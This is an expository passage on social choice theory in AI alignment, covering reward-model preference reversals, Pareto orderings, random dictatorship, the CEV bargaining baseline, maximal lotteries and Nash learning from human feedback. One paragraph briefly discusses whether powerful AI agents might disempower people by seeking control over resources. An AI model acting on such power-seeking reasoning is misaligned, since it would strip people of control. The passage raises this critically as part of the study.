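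*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops the assumption by adding a separate correction to each response's linear reward. The method requires a minimum gap in reward for every unanimous pair and every majority pair, leaving out some majority pairs if the majorities form a cycle. It then minimizes the total size of the corrections. A solution always exists, because the corrections alone could produce any ranking.

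The total size of the corrections is meant to show how far people's preferences are from anything a linear reward could express, but it also depends on the required gap. Even when a linear reward can satisfy all the requirements, the method needs corrections if the required gap is larger than that reward can provide. Nasipuri and colleagues show that no linear reward works exactly when we can multiply the feature differences of the required pairs by nonnegative numbers, not all zero, so that they add up to zero. A linear reward that met the requirements would give every difference a positive value, so the weighted sum would also have a positive value, but any linear reward gives a sum of zero the value zero. If there are no more responses than features plus one, and the responses are in general position, a linear reward can always meet the requirements.

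In the example with D, E, F and G, using the helpfulness score as the reward satisfies every majority preference and the unanimous one, even with the fourth response included. The linear model could therefore have ranked E above D, so the reversal came from the training penalty. But this reward ignores the annotator who cares about harmlessness, which illustrates Hollender and Kraiczy's doubt about always following the majority.

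Corrections don't help with a new response, because nobody has compared it with anything. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever the linear part alone fails to give a required pair the minimum gap, and then keep only the linear part. This gives up the guarantee, so they tested how often the linear reward reversed people's preferences.

Nasipuri and colleagues took their main dataset from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions and described the statements with up to 768 features. The table gives the share of pairs each method reversed, separating unanimous pairs from pairs where only a majority agreed.

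| | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 768 features | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| New method, 768 features | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Bradley–Terry, 500 features | 3.34% | 26.35% |
| New method, 500 features | 5.07% | 16.12% |
| Bradley–Terry, 150 features | 8.34% | 31.40% |
| New method, 150 features | 9.26% | 28.17% |

The linear Bradley–Terry model reversed some preferences that all five people shared, and did so more often when it had fewer features. This fits the explanation that reversals happen because the model can't adjust rewards separately. The new method was much better with all 768 features, but with fewer features it reversed more unanimous pairs than Bradley–Terry did.

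Its advantage on majority pairs also comes partly from training directly on those requirements, whereas Bradley–Terry is fitted to match win rates, which may justify overruling a narrow majority. Nasipuri and colleagues stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 steps and limited its coefficients, so incomplete training or the limit may explain some of its errors. They also counted reversals on the same rankings they used for training, so the results don't show how either method would treat new statements.

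### From counterexamples to deployed models

The counterexamples show that standard training can violate unanimity and be affected by copies, but they don't show how often deployed reward models fail. The unanimity proofs use very precisely placed responses and fixed features, whereas developers often train the features together with the rewards. The clone results assume that annotators compare every pair of responses, but in practice many responses appear in only one comparison.

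Deployed models could still fail these tests despite these differences. A large network trained on sparse data has to estimate the rewards of most responses from their similarity to others, which made the linear model fail. The Habermas Machine data show that reversals can occur with real people's rankings, but this evidence covers only a linear model on top of general-purpose features. To test a particular reward model, developers could add paraphrases of some responses to its training data, retrain it and compare the rewards. They could also collect new pairs on which all annotators agree and count how many the model reverses.

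A good result on such a test would cover only the reward model, not the language model trained with it. Halpern and colleagues stress that a property of the rewards need not carry over to the behaviour they produce. In the example with D and E, the reward gap is only 0.02, but at a β of 50 training would nearly triple the odds of giving D instead of E. Correcting the reward model may also fail to correct the behaviour. If the original model is ten times as likely to give D as E, and a corrected reward model puts E ahead by 0.02, the trained model will still give D more often at that β, even though its reward model now ranks the two responses as everyone does.

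## Does giving up a single utility function remove the conflicts?

Arrow's conditions and many of the later impossibility results require a complete and transitive ranking, which a utility function always provides. A procedure could return something weaker by leaving some options unranked, choosing a source at random, or allowing the group's preferences to form a cycle. Each of these removes some conflicts, but makes it harder for an agent to know what to do or discards information about what people want.

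### Leaving options unranked

The Pareto ordering ranks x at least as high as y if every source does, and leaves the two unranked if sources disagree. It passes the unit test because rescaling never changes which option a source prefers. It passes pairwise IIA because only the sources' rankings of x and y matter. It also stays the same when we swap equally weighted sources, rename options, copy an option, add a disaster like D, or split a situation by the colour of some ink.

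The exception is grouping. Suppose u and its exact reverse are separate sources. Whenever u ranks one option above another, its reverse ranks them the other way, so the Pareto ordering ranks neither above the other. If we first merge the two sources into a group with the utility function 0.2u, the group ranks options as u does, and so does the Pareto ordering.

The ordering's main weakness is that it rarely ranks one option above another. In the earlier example, u assigns A, B and C the values 1, 0.9 and 0, and v assigns them 0, 0.9 and 1. The ordering ranks B above an even gamble on A and C, but it doesn't rank B against A or C. If ten sources ranked options independently at random, they would all agree on about one pair in 500. A single new source with contrary values can undo any ranking, so one fake identity is enough to block a decision.

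Gaps can also lead an agent into a loss. Suppose it may swap freely between unranked options:

| | A | B | A, slightly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source u | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Source v | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The sources disagree about how B compares with A and with the damaged A. The agent may therefore swap A for B and then B for the damaged A, which both sources rank below A. It can avoid this by refusing anything that ranks below an option it has already given up, but then its choices depend on its past as well as its current options.

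### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function. He didn't rely on Arrow's theorem, which he thought might not apply to AI because it assumes that people's preferences are incomparable and that voters need a reason to be honest. The theorem does assume that preferences are incomparable, but none of its conditions concerns honesty.

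His argument comes from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. In one theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four plausible conditions produce a cycle. With illustrative numbers, it runs as follows:

- Start with 1,000 people at welfare 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at welfare 1. This isn't worse, because the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
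- Put everyone at welfare 2 instead. If the added group is large enough, this equal outcome is at least as good as the unequal one.
- Raise everyone to 3, which is better because everyone gains.
- Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. If the original 1,000 people are such a population, they are at least as good as the million at 3.

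The first three steps together make the last population better than the first, which contradicts the fourth. Eckersley suggests leaving some of these comparisons open, and proves that we have to leave at least two open. If we left only the fourth open, the other three would still rank the last population above the first.

Alternatively, an AI could assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle with n + 1 steps, at least one must be 1/(n + 1) or more.

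These proofs show how much uncertainty we need to avoid rejecting any of the conditions outright, but not that we should avoid doing so. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build a rejection into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which condition is wrong.

The agent still has to act. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, and he admits that none is ideal. When probabilities are available, he also suggests taking the action most likely to be best if its lead is large enough, and otherwise asking for supervision. But this rule is plurality voting with probabilities in place of votes, so a near-copy of the leading action can split its probability and put another action ahead. Comparing actions two at a time doesn't help either, because the comparisons can form a cycle, as majority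 votes can.

Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower people who posed no broad threat to those objectives. He offered no proof, and one reason to doubt the conjecture is that control over resources would help such an agent achieve most of the objectives it might consider.

### Are preferences the right input?

The gaps may begin within one person's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither without being indifferent. A slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice for someone who was indifferent, but often it wouldn't settle it for them. A utility function can't represent this because it assigns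 each country a number, so it must either rank one higher or rank them equally.

In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. They first evaluate the options by concepts such as honesty or beauty, then weigh these evaluations against one another where possible, and then decide. A stated preference is therefore only evidence of what the person values, and it may be a response to the wrong question. If most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their answers measures enjoyment but ignores the claims of the stories' authors. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, an AI that learns from the average of their harmfulness judgements will miss it too.

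Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms suited to its role, which the people affected negotiate and agree on. Their proposal gives developers a good reason to ask people better questions, and no invariance test can reveal that a developer asked the wrong one. But people also disagree about norms, so they need a procedure for choosing them. One of the paper's suggestions, a veto for copyright holders, deliberately gives up anonymity. Bargaining over norms also brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

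### Letting chance pick a source

Random dictatorship draws one source at random, according to the sources' weights, and lets it decide. Armstrong used such a draw only to set a scale. Rescaling a source's utilities doesn't affect the choice, and neither does copying an option or adding one that is nobody's favourite. Nobody has a reason to lie about their values, because a report matters only if its source is drawn, and then the source gets its reported favourite. But a person can double their chance of being drawn by registering twice.

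Random dictatorship can be worse for everyone than a compromise. In the example with A, B and C, it gives each source an expected utility of 0.5, while B would give each 0.9. It also gives one source complete control, which is alarming if an AI makes a single decision about the whole future. This matters less for a language model that answers millions of questions. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn several reward models from people who disagree and sample among the resulting policies, so that the answers together reflect the variety of views.

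Bargaining can restore the compromise. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. They favour proportional chances voting, where an option's chance of winning is its share of the votes. If u's and v's delegates each vote for their own favourite, both groups get an expected utility of 0.5, so both gain by agreeing to vote for B.

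Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* refers to Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model when discussing how the AI should weigh strong wishes against weak ones. In this model, delegates negotiate as if chance would settle the vote, although it doesn't. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, objected that this gives extra power to people who want to hurt others.

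Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Everyone else values a good future at 1 and that suffering at −100. If the talks fail, their expected utility is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would therefore accept a deal worth 0, in which the 1% use all the world's resources as they like in return for not hurting anyone. If the suffering is worth −10,000, the baseline falls to about −99, and everyone else would accept a guaranteed punishment worth −98 to avoid the gamble. Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note on the page that this was more than enough reason to reject the baseline.

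In the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a commenter said that true fanatics are rare and that people who advocate eternal torture would probably change their minds on reflection. The commenter also suggested that future minds might not be able to suffer much more intensely than they enjoy life. If the worst suffering were worth only −1, the baseline would be 0.98, and the 1% could extract very little. But we don't know whether either claim is true, and Cederborg answered that the rule gives the most power to whoever most wants to hurt others in any population.

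Cederborg proposed ignoring any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person agrees to let it count. The rule treats everyone alike and removes the threat, but someone has to decide which preferences are about whom. For example, a wish to live in a devout society could be about the believer's own life or the neighbours' lives.

### A group preference that runs in a circle

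*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) keeps Arrow's Pareto condition and IIA, strengthens non-dictatorship to anonymity, and drops transitivity. Its procedures compare lotteries over the options. Instead of being transitive, preferences must satisfy three milder conditions, including continuity, which guarantee that every full set of mixtures contains a best lottery.

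With five or more options and a sufficiently varied set of permitted preferences, only one procedure qualifies. To compare lotteries p and q, it draws one option from each lottery and picks a source at random. The group prefers p if the source is more likely to prefer p's option to q's than the reverse. For single options, this is majority rule.

Under the theorem, a source must prefer lottery p to lottery q exactly when p is more likely to produce the option the source ranks higher. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must therefore be indifferent between B and an even gamble on A and C, however good B is. This excludes the traveller who gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75, since that traveller would accept the gamble only with at least a 75% chance of Cardiff. The only remaining expected-utility maximizers sort all options into at most two levels, and for them the procedure amounts to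 approval voting.

This restriction makes IIA harmless because every strict preference between two options counts as 1 for the source that holds it, so no third option is needed to set the scale. But the restriction also discards strength of preference. In the example with A, B and C, the group is indifferent between B and the even gamble on A and C, even though both sources consider the gamble much worse. The Pareto condition holds only for the permitted preferences, which these sources don't have.

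Even one source's preferences can cycle. Suppose a source ranks four options a, b, c and d in that order, and compares three lotteries:

| Lottery | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| q | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| r | 0 | 60% | 0 | 40% |

It prefers p to q, because p gives the better option 60% of the time. It prefers q to r, because q does better 40% of the time and r does better 36%. It prefers r to p, because r does better 60% of the time. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments that found evidence of such preferences in people, and argue that the cycles do no harm if a best lottery always exists.

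The Pareto ordering also satisfies anonymity, IIA and the Pareto condition, but it isn't continuous. If u is indifferent between x and y and v prefers x, the ordering ranks x higher. If x then becomes even slightly worse than y for u, the ordering no longer ranks the two.

### Maximal lotteries

The group's best lotteries are the maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats by expected majority margin. The margin of x over y is the share of sources who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. In the earlier cycle, where three sources ranked the options ABC, BCA and CAB, the maximal lottery gives each option a chance of 1/3. Against A, it ties if A is drawn, loses by 1/3 if B is drawn and wins by 1/3 if C is drawn, so its expected margin is 0. The same holds against B and C.

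When three options form a cycle with unequal margins, each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to the margin between the other two. If one option beats every other by majority, it is chosen with certainty.

Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig had already proved in 2016 that this is the only rule with two kinds of consistency. Population consistency requires that if two separate groups choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the combined group's margins are averages of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that nothing beats in either group remains unbeaten. Composition consistency is the two-stage clone test that the single transferable vote failed. No rule that chooses options without lotteries can satisfy both.

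An exact copy of an option therefore only shares the original's probability. A near-copy can also change the probabilities of other options if some sources rank another option between it and the original. Suppose 501 of 1,000 voters prefer B to A, so B is certain to win. Someone adds a slightly improved version of A, which everyone prefers to the original and which two of the 501 also prefer to B. The new version beats B by 501 to 499, and B's chance falls from 100% to 0. Halpern and colleagues point out that such changes can occur however close the copy is to the original. The result is defensible because a majority prefers the new version to B, but any rule that follows bare majorities will be unstable near 50%.

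### Nash learning from human feedback

An ordinary reward model has to give every response a score, so it can't represent a majority cycle. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It trains a language model so that people prefer its responses as often as possible to those of its strongest possible rival, typically by training it against versions of itself. For a single prompt, and without a penalty for departing from the original model, the ideal result is a maximal lottery.

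In the "Describe Paris" experiment, 70% of the population prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food, and 60% prefer food to romance. The maximal lottery gives descriptions of romance a 40% chance, food 40% and art 20%. Adding descriptions of restaurants changed the winner under standard training. But if those are exact copies of the food descriptions, the maximal lottery still gives romance 40% and art 20%, and food and restaurants share the remaining 40%.

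### How much welfare can comparisons lose?

Both methods use only which response people chose, not how strongly they preferred it. In 2025, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured how much average utility this can lose, in results that Halpern and colleagues summarize. In their model, each annotator has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses y over z with probability σ(ηd), where d is how much more the annotator values y than z, and a larger η means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons.

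For large η, Nash learning has a distortion of at most about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee less. Choosing the highest-reward response after Bradley–Terry training has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most a constant times η².

An example with two responses shows where η/2 comes from. Suppose η is 10, 9% of annotators value y at 1 and z at 0, and the other 91% value y at 0 and z at 0.02. The first group almost always chooses y, and the second chooses z about 55% of the time. z wins slightly more than half of the comparisons, so both methods choose it. But the average utility is 0.09 for y and only 0.018 for z, about a fifth as much. More consistent annotators make the problem worse, because a slight preference then produces nearly as clear a choice as a strong one.

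This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning where disagreement is serious, though we can't infer from a worst-case bound which method does better on typical data. The guarantee also holds when training penalizes departures from the original model, provided we compare the result with policies that depart no further from it. But it requires everyone's utilities to share a common scale, which comparisons don't provide.

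Asking each person for slightly more information can help. If half the population strongly prefers y and half strongly prefers z, single comparisons split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Asking each person twice would separate the two cases, because people with strong preferences would repeat their answers and indifferent people often wouldn't. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some models, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out how preference types are distributed.

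### Sources with different time preferences

A reinforcement learning agent usually gets a reward that depends only on its current state and action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such a reward can't easily express a wish to keep a promise, because what counts as keeping it depends on what happened earlier. Silviu Pitis proved in 2023 that, under a set of plausible axioms, a reward that combines objectives that discount the future at different rates also has to depend on the agent's history, even if each objective's own reward doesn't.

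Suppose u multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, and v multiplies it by 0.5. Two steps from now, the agent will choose between X, worth 1 under u and 0 under v, and Y, worth 0 under u and 1.5 under v.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the start | 0.81 | 0.375 |
| Value two steps later, with equal weights again | 1 | 1.5 |
| Value two steps later, with v's weight reduced | 1 | 0.46 |

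At the start, the agent plans to choose X, but if it weighs the sources equally again when it has to choose, it switches to Y. To stick to the plan, it has to multiply v's weight by 0.5/0.9 at every step, so the reward for the same action in the same state depends on how long the agent has been running.

Pitis's solution needs only one extra parameter for each objective, and the agent can still have a single utility function over whole histories. But in this example, consistency removes almost all of v's influence. After ten steps, v's weight is less than 0.3% of its starting value, and the more patient source determines nearly every decision.
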